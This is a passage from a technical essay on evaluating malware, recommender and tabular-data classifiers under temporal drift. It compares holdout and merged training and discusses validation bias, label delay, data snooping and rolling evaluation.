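| Drebin, with duplicates | SVM | SCC | 6 of 15 | 0.20 |
| Drebin, without duplicates | XGBoost | XGBoost | 2 of 15 | 0.73 |
| APIGraph, with duplicates | SVM | SVM | 3 of 15 | 0.60 |
| APIGraph, without duplicates | SVM | SVM | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |

The biggest change is on Drebin with duplicates, where the SVM goes from first place to fifth. The top five methods were very close under holdout training, with scores from 44.3 to 47.2, but ranged from 63.6 to 74.7 under merged training. One of the six changes is negligible, since XGBoost beat the SVM by only 0.1 points after merging. The others are larger. For example, the SCC went from 1.6 points behind the SVM to 11.1 points ahead.

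Without duplicates, the same classifier won under holdout and merged training on both datasets, but the margin could change a great deal. On Drebin, XGBoost led the HCC by 11.5 points under holdout training and by 2.8 under merged training. An operator who saw only the holdout scores might rule out the HCC, but the merged scores make it a reasonable candidate if it has other advantages.

For recommenders, Gusak and colleagues conclude that retraining does not substantially change the ranking. Tau between the test scores before and after retraining was 0.6 to 0.9 for global temporal and user-based validation, and 0.4 to 0.6 for last-item validation. They call the 0.6 to 0.9 range strong agreement, though at a tau of 0.6 one pair in five changes order.

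The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Apart from Drebin with duplicates, the malware values are also 0.6 or above. The recommender study compares neural networks with a similar purpose, which probably gain similar amounts from newer data. The malware study compares very different methods, and on Drebin the contrastive networks gained at least about twice as much as the random forest. Rankings change when methods with close holdout scores gain different amounts.

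The test date can also change the ranking of methods, with either kind of training. Scheidt and Beel (2021), in *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, tested six algorithms on ten datasets at successive dates, each time using all the data available up to then. Performance changed over time on nine of the datasets, and the ranking of the algorithms changed on six. So if a different method wins after merging at a single cut-off, that is only weak evidence that merging favours that method in general.

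Mixing holdout and merged scores poses the greatest risk to a ranking. On Drebin without duplicates, XGBoost beats the HCC under either kind of training. But if a paper compared the HCC's merged score of 56.7 with XGBoost's holdout score of 47.3, the HCC would appear to win by 9.4 points. This could easily happen when researchers copy a competitor's score from an earlier publication. Gusak and colleagues note that academic studies of recommenders often skip retraining or don't report whether they retrained.

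Some papers do report which training method they used. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) splits each dataset by date into 90% training, 5% validation and 5% test data, and retrains every model on the first two parts after tuning, so all its scores are merged scores. It assigns random dates to datasets that have none. On those datasets, merging can't reduce a real training lag, so any benefit must come from the extra examples.

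A single study can also mix holdout and merged training by design. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of methods for biomedical tables, merges the training and validation data for models that don't need validation data during training. For XGBoost, other boosted trees and several neural networks, it keeps the validation data separate to monitor training, so these models learn from fewer examples than the others. This may reflect practice if users of boosted trees also hold back data for early stopping. If they instead fix the number of trees and refit on all the data, as Alam and colleagues did with XGBoost, the benchmark puts boosted trees at a disadvantage.

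## Which past data should choose the model's settings?

The newest labelled months usually resemble the coming months most closely, so they are the best data for choosing settings and often the best data to train on. An evaluator cannot use an example for both purposes at once, because a model tends to do better on examples it has trained on than on new ones.

Merged training avoids this by using the newest months first to choose the settings and then to train the final model. An evaluator can instead choose the settings using the oldest months, a random sample from the whole period, or a small part of every month. Each of these options leaves most or all of the newest data for training.

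### Validation bias

Validation bias arises when the validation data are closer in time to the training data than the test data are. The table shows how many months pass between the end of each Drebin model's training data and the validation and test apps.

| Period | Dates | Holdout model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | January–June 2020 | 1–6 months, mean 3.5 | trains on these apps |
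| Test | July 2020–December 2021 | 7–24 months, mean 15.5 | 1–18 months, mean 9.5 |

The search therefore favors settings whose models do well three or four months after their training data end, while the holdout score depends on how they do after more than 15 months. Suppose one combination of settings gives an error of 5% plus 1 percentage point per month of lag, and another gives 8% plus half a point per month. The first has a lower error on the validation data (8.5% against 9.75% at a lag of 3.5 months) but a higher error on the test data (20.5% against 15.75% at 15.5 months).

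Merging reduces this mismatch as well as the training lag. If errors grow with age in the same way after merging, the first combination still has the higher error over the full 18 months (14.5% versus 12.75%). But if the operator replaces the detector after six months, the merged model is used only at lags of one to six months, the same lags as in validation, and the first combination is the right choice.

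### A benchmark with dated validation data

Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) built *TabReD*, a benchmark for prediction from tables, where each row is an example and each column a feature. They had examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and set aside those with quality problems. Of the rest, 53 probably drift, but only 15 of these had the timestamps needed to split them by time.

TabReD has eight datasets from competitions and commercial systems. Three are classification tasks, such as predicting loan defaults, and five involve predicting a number, such as a house price or a delivery time. Each dataset has a training period, followed by a validation period and a test period. The validation data are used to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. The tested model never trains on them, so TabReD's published scores are holdout scores.

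Boosted trees and a fairly simple neural network did best. Retrieval models, which base each prediction on similar training examples, did worse here than on older benchmarks. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that drift may make old examples less useful for predicting new ones.

### Four arrangements of the same data

Cai and Ye, in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, asked how much of this weakness comes from the split. They kept TabReD's test periods and rearranged only the data before the cut-off. In the table, a block is a stretch of data the size of the validation set. The last two columns give the number of blocks from the training data to the validation set and to the test set.

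| Split | Order before the cut-off | Training to validation | Training to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | training, unused, validation | 1 | 2 |
| (b) | unused, training, validation | 0 | 1 |
| (c) | training, validation, unused | 0 | 2 |
| (d) | validation, training, unused | 0 | 1 |

Comparing pairs of splits isolates one change at a time:

- Splits (a) and (b) have the same validation and test data, but (b) trains on data one block newer. This shorter training lag improved performance by 1.62% on average.
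- Splits (a) and (c) have the same training and test data. In (c), validation follows directly after training while the test is two blocks away, so validation bias is larger. Using (a) instead improved performance by 0.59%.
- Splits (b) and (d) have the same training and test data, but (d) validates on the block before training instead of the block after it. This cost 0.91%.

The percentages are relative improvements, meaning increases in AUC for classification and decreases in root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical error, for the other tasks. They are averages over eight datasets and three neural methods. ModernNCA, a retrieval model, gained the most from the shorter lag (2.19%). TabM, which combines several networks, gained the most from lower validation bias (0.83%).

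Split (b) still has a lag of one block, so the 1.62% measures the effect of moving a fixed-size training window forward, not of removing the lag. This is a lag effect, and the full gain from merging would also include a size effect.

### Two datasets supply most of the gain

Cai and Ye's scores for each dataset show that the averages depend heavily on Sberbank Housing, which contains Moscow house sales, and Ecom Offers, where the task is to predict who will redeem a discount. The last column below is recalculated from the published scores.

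| Change | All eight datasets | Without these two |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter training lag | +1.62% | +0.03% |
| Lower validation bias | +0.59% | +0.20% |
| Older validation data | −0.91% | −0.17% |

Newer training data reduced the error on Sberbank Housing by 5% to 14%, depending on the method. On the weather data, it increased the error for all three methods by 0.6% to 1.2%, perhaps because moving the window forward removed older examples from the same season as the test data.

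Cai and Ye argue for training on the newest data because the 1.62% gain from doing so exceeds the 0.91% drop from validating on older data. On the other six datasets, the average gain is smaller than the average drop, although both are small enough to be mostly noise. The case for training on the newest data is therefore strong where drift is fast and weak elsewhere.

The two influential datasets are also the most unevenly sampled over time. Cai and Ye kept the number of examples in each block equal, so blocks in these datasets can cover very different lengths of time. That makes it harder to attribute the gains to a particular lag.

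### Validating on the oldest data or on a random sample

Cai and Ye finally recommend a split that validates on the oldest data and trains on everything after it, up to the cut-off. This split has no training lag. The tested model is also the one whose settings and stopping point the evaluator chose, so those choices don't have to carry over to a new fit. The drawback is that the model never trains on the oldest data.

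This works if predicting backwards in time is about as hard as predicting forwards, as it is under steady drift. In the moving-boundary example, a model trained on months 7 to 18 has the same average error, 9%, on months 1 to 6 as on months 19 to 24. Malware may be less symmetrical. New families often reuse old code, so a detector trained on newer malware may recognise older malware more easily than one trained on older malware recognises newer.

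Cai and Ye support the assumption by measuring the distance between data from different dates, which they found to be similar for pairs of dates equally far apart. But the distance from January to June is by definition the same as from June to January, so the measurements cannot show that a model's errors are equal in both directions.

They also tried randomly splitting all the data before the cut-off. The table compares both alternatives with TabReD's original split, with results averaged over 11 methods.

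| Validation data | Performance | Spread across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest data | +2.18% | +17% |
| Random sample | +2.17% | +154% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the test scores. For the random split it covers three samples with 15 random seeds each, while for the dated splits it covers 15 seeds on one split, so some of the increase comes from redrawing the sample. Boosted trees also inflate the average increase, because their results hardly vary between seeds on a fixed split. LightGBM's spread rose by 616%, but the median increase over the 11 methods was 75%.

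A larger spread can still be worth accepting if average performance improves. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (Cai and Ye, 2025) gives full results for the original and random splits. With random validation, XGBoost's RMSE on Sberbank Housing improved from 0.2475 to 0.2298, while its standard deviation rose from 0.0004 to 0.0016, but its AUC on HomeCredit Default worsened from 0.863 to 0.845.

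In the same results, the plain neural network gained 4.3% on average from random validation, the most of any method. About half of that gain came from HomeCredit Default, where its AUC rose from 0.473, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.553, still too low to be useful for predicting loan defaults.

### Why a random validation split need not leak

Cai and Ye set the test period aside first, then randomly split only the earlier data into training and validation sets. Every training and validation example is therefore older than every test example, which satisfies constraint C1 from *TESSERACT*. A random split of the whole dataset would let the model train on examples from the test period.

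The validation score is still a poor forecast of later accuracy, because the training and validation examples come from the same months. If an evaluator trains the moving-boundary learner on a random part of months 1 to 18 and validates it on the rest, the average error is 4.5% on the validation data but 9.5% in month 19. The evaluator can use the validation score to help choose settings, but needs the later test period to estimate accuracy in use.

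Random splits of real data often overstate performance in the same way. On *Aeolus* (2025), a dataset of flight delays, a random split raised the AUC of seven models by 0.057 on average. On TabReD, Rubachev and colleagues found that random test data also exaggerated XGBoost's lead over neural networks.

### Does random validation choose the wrong settings?

Validating on random examples from the training period can also favour settings that fit the past too closely. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) tested this in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* on eight tasks, seven of them with dated splits, using from 10,000 to about ten million training examples. They kept the training data the same and chose settings and stopping points either on later data or on random examples from the training period.

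With small training sets, choosing settings on random or later validation data usually made little difference to performance on later test data. The results began to diverge at around a million training examples. Beyond that, neural networks tuned on random examples kept improving on data from the training period but got worse on later data, most clearly for weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM usually showed a smaller gain or a milder decline. With later validation data, performance on later test data generally improved or levelled off as the training set grew.

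This does not contradict Cai and Ye's result. Their random split also moved the newest examples into training, whereas the 2026 experiment changed only the validation data. Cai and Ye's largest dataset has about 424,000 examples, which is below the size at which the problem appeared. An operator with several million examples has more reason to choose settings on later data.

*Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, uses a compromise for its dated tasks. It usually divides the data before each cut-off into eight time intervals and trains eight models, each with a different interval held out for validation. For boosted trees and ordinary neural networks, it averages the eight models' predictions instead of fitting a final model. Seven of the eight models are trained on the newest interval, so the average loses little recent information.

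The benchmark also tested random validation on its dated tasks and on tasks where whole groups, such as hospitals, must stay together. The methods ranked in the same order as with dated or grouped validation (Kendall's tau of 1.00), but average performance was worse. The published summary combines the two kinds of task, so it does not show how much dated validation alone helped. For recommenders, the user-based validation tested by Gusak and colleagues keeps recent data in training, as random validation does.

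### How many months should the validation data cover?

Suppose an evaluator has kept some labelled examples from every month out of training. Using only the latest month gives a noisy estimate of a model's current error, while using many months includes outdated data. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a method for choosing how many months to use without knowing how fast the data drift.

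Let $\mu_j$ be the model's true average loss in period $j$, and $\hat\mu_k$ its measured average loss over the latest $k$ periods, which contain $n_k$ validation examples. For a fixed window with at least two examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$|\hat\mu_k-\mu_t| \le \underbrace{\max_{t-k+1\le j\le t}|\mu_j-\mu_t|}_{\phi(k):\ \text{bias}} + \underbrace{\sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n_k}}+\frac{2M\log(2/\delta)}{3n_k}}_{\psi(k):\ \text{noise}}$$

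Here $t$ is the current period, $\sigma_k^2$ is the average variance of the loss within the periods, and $M$ is the range of possible losses, which is 1 if the loss counts errors. The bias term is the largest difference between the current loss and the loss in any period of the window. Lengthening the window never reduces the bias term and generally reduces the noise term.

Neither term is directly observable. For the noise, Han and colleagues use the variance in the sample and slightly larger constants, which gives $\hat\psi(k)$. For the bias, they compare the window with every shorter one and count only the part of the difference that noise cannot explain:

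$$\hat\phi(k)=\max_{i\le k}\Big(|\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_i|-\big[\hat\psi(k)+\hat\psi(i)\big]\Big)_+$$

The plus sign means that negative values become zero. The method picks the $k$ with the smallest $\hat\phi(k)+\hat\psi(k)$.

For example, suppose the evaluator considers only two windows. A detector's error is 12% over the latest month, with a noise allowance of 2 points, and 7% over the latest six months, with an allowance of 1 point. The errors differ by 5 points, of which noise can account for 3, so the estimated bias of the longer window is 2 points. Adding that window's noise allowance gives a total of 3 points, compared with 2 for the single month, so the method picks the single month. If the six-month error were 10%, noise could account for the whole difference, and the method would pick the longer window.

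With high probability, the resulting estimate is as accurate as the bound for the best window, up to a logarithmic factor. If the loss changes by at most $\Delta$ per period and each period supplies one example, the bound is roughly

$$(k-1)\Delta+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The best window is then of order $\Delta^{-2/3}$ and the error of order $\Delta^{1/3}$, as for the training windows that Mazzetto and Upfal studied. If $\Delta$ is 0.001, the window is about 100 periods and the error about 0.1, ignoring constants. The method achieves this order of error without needing $\Delta$ as an input.

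Larger monthly samples favour shorter windows. With $B$ examples a month, the noise term becomes $1/\sqrt{kB}$. If the error drifts by one point a month, this simplified bound is smallest with a three-month window for 100 examples a month, and with a one-month window for 3,000. A malware analyst with thousands of reliable labels each month would therefore have little reason to use older validation data, unless drift were much slower.

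#### Comparing models instead of scoring them

Han and colleagues choose between two models by applying the same method to the difference between the models' losses. This can justify a longer window. Suppose one detector's error rises from 6% to 12% over several months while another's rises from 7% to 13%. The old months give a misleading estimate of either detector's current error, but the difference is always one percentage point, so they are still useful for choosing the better detector.

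For more than two candidates, the method runs a knockout tournament. Choosing among 200 combinations of settings takes 199 comparisons in eight rounds. The tournament's guarantee applies to predicting a bounded number under squared error, and it assumes that the distribution of inputs stays the same. Malware data would violate that assumption.

On artificial data with strong drift and little noise, the adaptive method beat all five fixed windows. On two real datasets, it had lower error than the worst fixed windows but did not beat the best. The first task was to estimate the weekly share of machine-learning preprints that concern deep learning. The mean excess error, in thousandths, was 2.4 for the adaptive method, 6.7 for a one-week window and 1.7 for a 64-week window. The second task was to predict apartment prices in Dubai from ten candidate models a month. The mean squared error was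 0.071 for the adaptive method, 0.069 for a four-month window and 0.095 for a 256-month window, which in practice included all the data. The experiments set $M$ to zero, which removes part of the noise allowance, so they tested a simplified version of the method.

Han and colleagues' guarantee, like Mazzetto and Upfal's for training windows, covers only the current period, not the model's later performance. The validation data must also stay out of training. In the Dubai experiment, 20% of each month's sales went to validation, so training could still use data from every month, including the latest.

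### An early test on malware

Before these studies of tabular data, *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* compared recent and random validation data for a neural network that detects malicious Windows files. The training data were 700,000 random files from 2017 and 2018. The 120,000 validation files were either a random sample from the same collection or its newest files.

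The table gives accuracy on two later test sets. BODMAS has malicious and benign files from 2019 and 2020. The MalwareBazaar set has only malware, from 2020 to 2023, so accuracy on it is the share of malware detected.

| Loss used in training | Validation data | BODMAS | MalwareBazaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 92.5% | 36.4% |
| Ordinary | Recent | 93.4% | 35.5% |
| Modified | Random | 90.8% | 48.8% |
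| Modified | Recent | 91.3% | 49.7% |

Maillet and Marais found that, with the ordinary loss, recent validation data improved results on the nearer test set but worsened them on the more distant one. With a loss modified to resist drift, recent validation data improved results on both. They conclude that recent validation data are beneficial, but every difference is below one point, and they report no variation between random seeds. They also chose the strength of the modified loss using results on these two test sets, so the absolute scores for that loss are probably too high.

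The effect of the validation data is small compared with the drop in detection between the two test sets. Even the best combination missed half the malware from MalwareBazaar.

### Do the settings still fit after merging?

Merged training assumes that settings chosen for an older, smaller training set also suit a newer, larger one. Researchers often make this assumption without testing it. For instance, *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (2026), which compares ways of searching for settings, trains on a random 80% of the available data, chooses settings on the other 20%, and then retrains on everything. The final model has 25% more examples from the same source. Merging on Drebin adds 44%, and all the extra apps are newer, so the assumption is riskier there.

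Recent evidence suggests that a neural network width chosen before a merge should still be suitable after the merge adds 44% or 78% more examples. In their 2026 experiments, Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 networks of 11 widths on training sets that doubled in size at each step. When they chose and tested the networks on later data, about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best performance on most datasets, and larger networks brought little or no consistent gain even with more training data.

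This did not hold for random validation and test data, where larger networks became more useful as the training set grew. The experiment also chose the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the stopping point separately for each training size, so it provides no evidence that those settings carry over.

The settings chosen for boosted trees can depend on which past data the evaluator uses. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* tuned five kinds of model separately under three date-based validation schemes. The maximum depth chosen for XGBoost ranged from 3 to 7, while random forest kept nearly unconstrained trees under all three schemes. Such variation matters only if the different depths lead to more than slight differences in performance.

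Another experiment by Rubachev and colleagues bears on how much data the choice of settings needs. They deliberately widened the gap between training and later data, for example by training on flights from March to December 2020, validating on 2023 and testing on 2024. They compared two uses of the validation data, with validation sets of 5,000 to 40,000 examples:

- A plain neural network used them only to choose settings and a stopping point. It was generally stable or improved as the older training set grew, and larger validation sets brought little benefit.
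- TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained model that receives labelled examples as input instead of changing its weights, used them as extra examples. Larger validation sets helped considerably, especially when there were few older examples. But performance still declined as more older examples were added.

If 5,000 recent examples choose settings about as well as 40,000, an evaluator could validate on 5,000 and train on the other 35,000. Rubachev and colleagues did not test this split, and they leave open how best to divide recent data between validation and training. They suggest that neural networks could benefit from refitting, but they did not check whether the settings chosen before a merge are still the best ones after it.

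An operator can make that comparison on past data. On Drebin, the ordinary search already trains 200 models on 2019 and scores them on January to June 2020. The operator could first train the same 200 combinations of settings on January to June 2019, choose the best one on July to December, and see how it ranks in the ordinary search. If it ranks near the top, the settings still worked well after the two half-years were merged for training. The check requires 200 extra fits on a smaller dataset and doesn't use the test period, but it covers only one date.

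## When does merged training overstate deployed accuracy?

A merged score measures a model trained on correct labels for everything up to the cut-off and put into use the next day. Many operators cannot train such a model because their labels arrive late. Others can, but they keep using it for much longer than the test period. An evaluator can also inflate the score by training on labels that were not available at the time, by repeatedly checking results on the test period, or by ignoring failed training runs.

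### Labels that arrive late

In the moving-boundary example, the dividing point between benign and malicious apps rises by one point a month. Merged training on months 1 to 18 gives an error of 9.5% in month 19. If labels take three months to arrive, the operator can train only on months 1 to 15. The resulting model has its cut at 0.37 and an error of 11.0%, halfway between the 9.5% of merged training and the 12.5% of holdout training. With a drift of $d$ points a month, a label delay of $g$ months adds $dg/2$ points to the error.

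Malware labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with dozens of antivirus programs. Researchers commonly call a file malicious if at least four programs flag it and benign if none do. These programs often miss new malware at first. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian et al., 2015) cites a study in which 66% of malware was detected within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) reports that VirusTotal sometimes takes several months or even years to flag a malicious file.

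Individual antivirus programs often change their verdicts. In *Maat* (2020), almost 85% of a set of Android apps had at least one changed verdict between two scan dates. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues) reports daily scans of 14,423 new Windows files for over a year. Only about 9% of the files had no verdict changes after day 50. However, more than half of all changes were reversed the next day, and most did not affect the overall label. When a file was labeled malicious if at least two programs flagged it, the label changed at some point for about 3% of files. A stable label can still be wrong, because a malicious file that every program misses all year keeps the label "benign".

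*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared older and newer detection counts for 369,906 malicious Android apps dated 2013 to 2025. Only 0.8% of them now count as benign, although the share was 5.2% for apps from 2017. Detection counts changed much more often than labels. Among apps from 2019, 55% gained detections and 22% lost some. About 12% of all the malware had exactly four detections, so losing one would put such an app below the usual threshold. The comparison covers only apps already labelled malicious, so it leaves out revisions from benign to malicious, which matter most for label delay.

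Payment fraud comes to light faster. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a working fraud detection system, only 1% of cards were blocked within an hour of their first fraudulent payment and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), labels can be late or missing because investigators can check only a few of the alerts and some customers rarely read their card statements.

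A ten-day labeling delay has little effect on a model that stays in use for a year, but a large effect on one retrained every night. Fraudulent payments look legitimate until someone reports them, and about 70% of affected cards are still active one day after the first fraud. A bank that trained on yesterday's payments without waiting for reports would therefore train its model to treat most of yesterday's fraud as legitimate.

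The labels that arrive early are also not a random sample. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an accuracy estimate from the labels received so far is biased if the delay depends on the model's decision or on the label itself, and merely out of date otherwise. Fraud investigators, for example, mostly check payments that the detector has flagged, so the early labels cover a much larger share of its false alarms than of its misses.

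### Putting the delay into the split

The remedy is to leave a gap as long as the delay between the newest training example and the first test example. With a three-month delay, merged training on the Drebin data would work like this:

1. To choose the settings, train on January to September 2019, skip October to December, and validate on January to March 2020.
2. With the chosen settings, train the final model on January 2019 to March 2020.
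3. Skip April to June 2020 and test from July.

The gap before the validation period is necessary because a model released in January 2020 would have had no labels for apps newer than September. It also means the validation apps are one to three months past the gap, like the apps the final model classifies in its first three months of use.

If the dataset records when each label arrived, the evaluator can instead train on only the examples that had labels by the cut-off. This matches deployment more closely than a fixed gap when delays vary, but the newest months of training data will contain mainly the malware that antivirus programs found easy to recognise. If the delay is unknown, the evaluator can repeat the test with gaps of one, three and six months and report how much the score changes.

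The usual test for detectors that keep learning reveals each app's label immediately after the prediction. *ActDroid* (2024) added a realistic label delay for Android malware and found that accuracy fell significantly. It also found that design choices made without the delay could be misleading, so a gap may change which method looks best.

Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, simulated various label delays on a stream of 250 batches of 500 Android apps. They retrained a random forest whenever a statistical test signalled drift. Their measure, exposure, counts a missed malicious app again in every batch until the detector catches it. With one drift test, delaying the labels by 81 batches, about a third of the stream, raised total exposure by 50%; with another, a delay of 61 batches did so. Beyond those delays, retraining brought no benefit. Because exposure accumulates,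 a 50% rise does not mean 50% more errors on new apps. The delay also affects a merged model only once if the operator never retrains it, whereas it affects every update of a detector that keeps learning.

### How long the model stays in use

The merged model's error of 9.5% applies only to month 19. It rises to 20.5% by month 30 and averages 15.0% over those twelve months. A three-month label delay would raise the average to 16.5%. Holdout training doesn't solve this problem, because its month 19 error of 12.5% also underestimates the average error for an operator who plans to keep the merged model for a year.

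The performance of real detectors does not decline linearly over time. Haque and colleagues trained four methods on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later years. The mean F1 of LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, was 97.5% on apps from the same two years, 59.5% on 2016–2017 and 47.2% on 2018–2025. The first figure overstates the baseline, because the test apps came from the last month of each year, and those from December 2013 were older than half the training data. The later scores also varied between years, with standard deviations of about 28 points.

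On APIGraph, the F1 of the same method trained on 2012 was about 83% in 2013 and 66% in 2014, then averaged 69% over 2015 to 2018. Most of the loss came early, so projecting the first year's decline forward would have been far too pessimistic. Haque and colleagues used different class shares and features in the two datasets, so the scores are hard to compare, but both cases show why a short test is a poor guide to long-term use.

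The test should last as long as the operator plans to keep the model, and the reported figure should average the monthly scores over that time. A test that is too long, such as the 66 months that Alam and colleagues use for APIGraph, understates deployed accuracy for an operator who replaces the detector every year.

### Labels settled after the cut-off

Constraint C1 from *TESSERACT* requires training apps to be older than test apps, but it doesn't limit when the training labels were settled. Suppose an evaluator builds a dataset in 2023 and looks up all the labels then. A malicious app from June 2020 that every antivirus program missed at first now has the correct label. A model trained "as of July 2020" can learn from that label, although no operator could have done so at the time. Related files are much easier to detect once one member of a malware family has the right label, so the evaluation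 skips the hardest step, which is detecting a family before any member is correctly labeled.

Miller and colleagues measured the effect on 1.1 million files submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. They retrained a detector every week and tested it on the following week's files. The final labels came from scans made at least eight months after each file first appeared. The detector caught 91% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5% when trained on these final labels, but only 72% when trained on the verdicts available at the time. Random cross-validation gave a detection rate just one point higher than date-ordered training with final labels, so sorting the files by date removed almost none of the overstatement.

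A further experiment revealed the final labels after a fixed delay. The table gives detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Labels used in training | Malware detected |
|---|---|
| Final labels from the start | 92% |
| Final labels one week after a file appears | 84% |
| Final labels four weeks after a file appears | 80% |
| Only verdicts from scans made by then | 76% |

Half of the 16-point drop comes from the first week. This is plausible for a detector retrained weekly, because the newest files are the most useful for recognising next week's malware but have the least reliable labels. A detector trained once on a year or more of apps has a smaller share of immature labels, so it should lose less. The data are more than a decade old, and antivirus programs may now respond at a different speed.

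Revised labels probably inflate merged scores more than holdout scores. By a cut-off at the end of June 2020, antivirus companies have had at least six months to correct their verdicts on apps from 2019, but only days or weeks for apps from June. Later corrections therefore improve the labels of the validation months most, and only merged models are trained on those months. If the Drebin and APIGraph labels were settled after the cut-offs, these corrections could explain part of the gain from merging that Alam and colleagues measured, though nobody seems to have tested how much.

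An evaluator needs to train and validate with the labels as they stood at the cut-off, and test with the most mature labels available. Arp and colleagues recommend waiting for labels to become stable, which is good advice for the test data but causes the problem just described if applied to the training data too. They also warn against removing test examples with uncertain labels.

Researchers often cannot recover old verdicts. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) notes that VirusTotal does not give researchers access to past scans and keeps changing the set of programs it runs. Researchers therefore have to save dated copies themselves, but 104 of the 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed used a single snapshot. Without dated verdicts, the best substitute is a gap long enough to exclude the months whose labels would still have been unreliable.

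### Looking at the test period more than once

Arp and colleagues use "data snooping" for any use of information in training that would not be available in practice. They describe three forms:

- test snooping, when researchers use the test data before the final evaluation, for example to choose features;
- temporal snooping, when they ignore the order of events;
- selective snooping, when they clean the data with information from the whole dataset, such as statistics for removing outliers.

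"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" found data snooping at least partly present in 73% of 30 papers from leading security conferences. The figure combines test, temporal and selective snooping, so it does not show in how many papers the researchers tuned on their test data. In a survey of the papers' authors, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that snooping is easy to avoid.

When researchers test many versions of a detector and report the best score, that score tends to be too high. Suppose ten detectors are equally good and each measured F1 has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will score about 1.5 points too high on average. With 200 detectors, the excess is about 2.7 points. Errors on the same test apps are usually correlated, which makes the excess smaller. Researchers rarely count how many versions they have tried.

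An evaluator can use the test period to decide whether to merge, and the resulting score can then be too high even without random error. In the earlier example, the dividing point jumps from 0.40 to 0.50 for months 13 to 18 and then either stays at 0.50 or returns to 0.40. The table shows the error in month 19.

| Rule | Change lasts | Change reverses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always holdout | 10.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
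| Always merged | 6.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Whichever did better in month 19 | 6.7% | 0% | 3.3% |

The average is calculated as if both outcomes were equally likely. An operator at the end of month 18 doesn't know which will happen and can expect 5.0% from either rule. An evaluator who runs both rules and publishes the better result reports 3.3% on average.

Evaluators should therefore decide whether to merge before testing, based on earlier cut-offs or the operator's real procedure. To compare merged and holdout training, they can publish both scores. Arp and colleagues recommend setting the test data aside early and keeping them separate until the final evaluation. That is not enough for well-known public datasets, because earlier papers have already shown which methods work on them. Arp and colleagues advise adding a test on more recent data, which also gives a new cut-off.

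### A final fit that nobody has checked

Merging leaves no labelled apps for checking the final model, so a bad fit can reach users unnoticed. A fault in the newest data may also enter the model only when the operator adds the validation months. For example, a change in the feature-extraction software could leave some features blank from March onwards.

The evaluator does see such failures in the test period. If the evaluator treats them as accidents and reruns the training, the published score leaves out a risk that the operator still bears. Suppose 19 of 20 merged fits have an F1 of 60% and the other has 10%. The average is 57.5%, but an evaluator who discards the failure reports 60%. The evaluator should include every completed run in the average and also report the worst one.

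An operator can catch gross failures without labels by comparing the holdout and merged models' predictions on the same recent apps. In the moving-boundary example, their predictions differ only on apps between 0.355 and 0.385, or 3% of the total. A difference of 30% would be a reason to stop the release. This check does not show which model is right, and it misses faults the models share.

Label delay provides a better check, but only after deployment. The apps in the gap are not in the training data, and their labels arrive during the model's first months of use. With a three-month delay, the operator can start measuring the merged model's accuracy on the oldest of these apps almost as soon as the model is deployed.

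### The case for holdout training

Holdout training is most justified when the operator will release the exact model that passed validation. Some organisations may require this, for instance because any retraining would restart a reviewer's approval process. The holdout score then measures the deployed model. In the moving-boundary example, the merged score would understate that model's error by three points.

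The argument also has some force for organisations that retrain rarely, because a bad model that goes unnoticed can do damage for a year instead of a week. Over twelve months, the merged model in the example has an average error of 15.0%, compared with 18.0% for the holdout model. If a failed merged fit would mislabel 45% of apps all year, merging would still give the lower average error unless more than one fit in ten failed unnoticed. An operator who cares mainly about avoiding a disaster might reasonably accept the extra three percentage points of error. However, if the operator merges before release, retraining rarely does not make the holdout score a better forecast of deployed accuracy.

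When labels arrive slowly, the holdout score can be more accurate than the merged score, even for an operator who trains on all the labelled data available. With a six-month validation period and steady drift, the holdout error is closer than the merged error to the deployed error once labels take more than three months to arrive. At a delay of six months, the holdout error equals the deployed error, because the operator's labelled data end where the holdout training data do. At longer delays, the holdout error is also too low. The match at six months also depends on the settings, because the evaluator chose them using validation labels that the operator would not yet have had. A merged evaluation with the correct gap between training and test data avoids this mismatch and works for any delay, but it requires an estimate of how long labels take to arrive.

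## What changes when the classifier is retrained regularly?

An operator who retrains every month uses each model for only a month, so what matters is how successive models perform, each in its first month. Rolling evaluation estimates this by moving the training cut-off forward through past data, retraining at each step and testing on the next period.

### Rolling evaluation step by step

To imitate monthly retraining from month 19 onwards, an evaluator would:

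1. Set the cut-off at the end of month 18 and train a model on the labelled examples available at that point.
2. Test the model on month 19 alone.
3. Move the cut-off to the end of month 19, add any labels that have arrived since, and train a new model.
4. Test the new model on month 20, and continue until the data run out.
5. Average the monthly scores.

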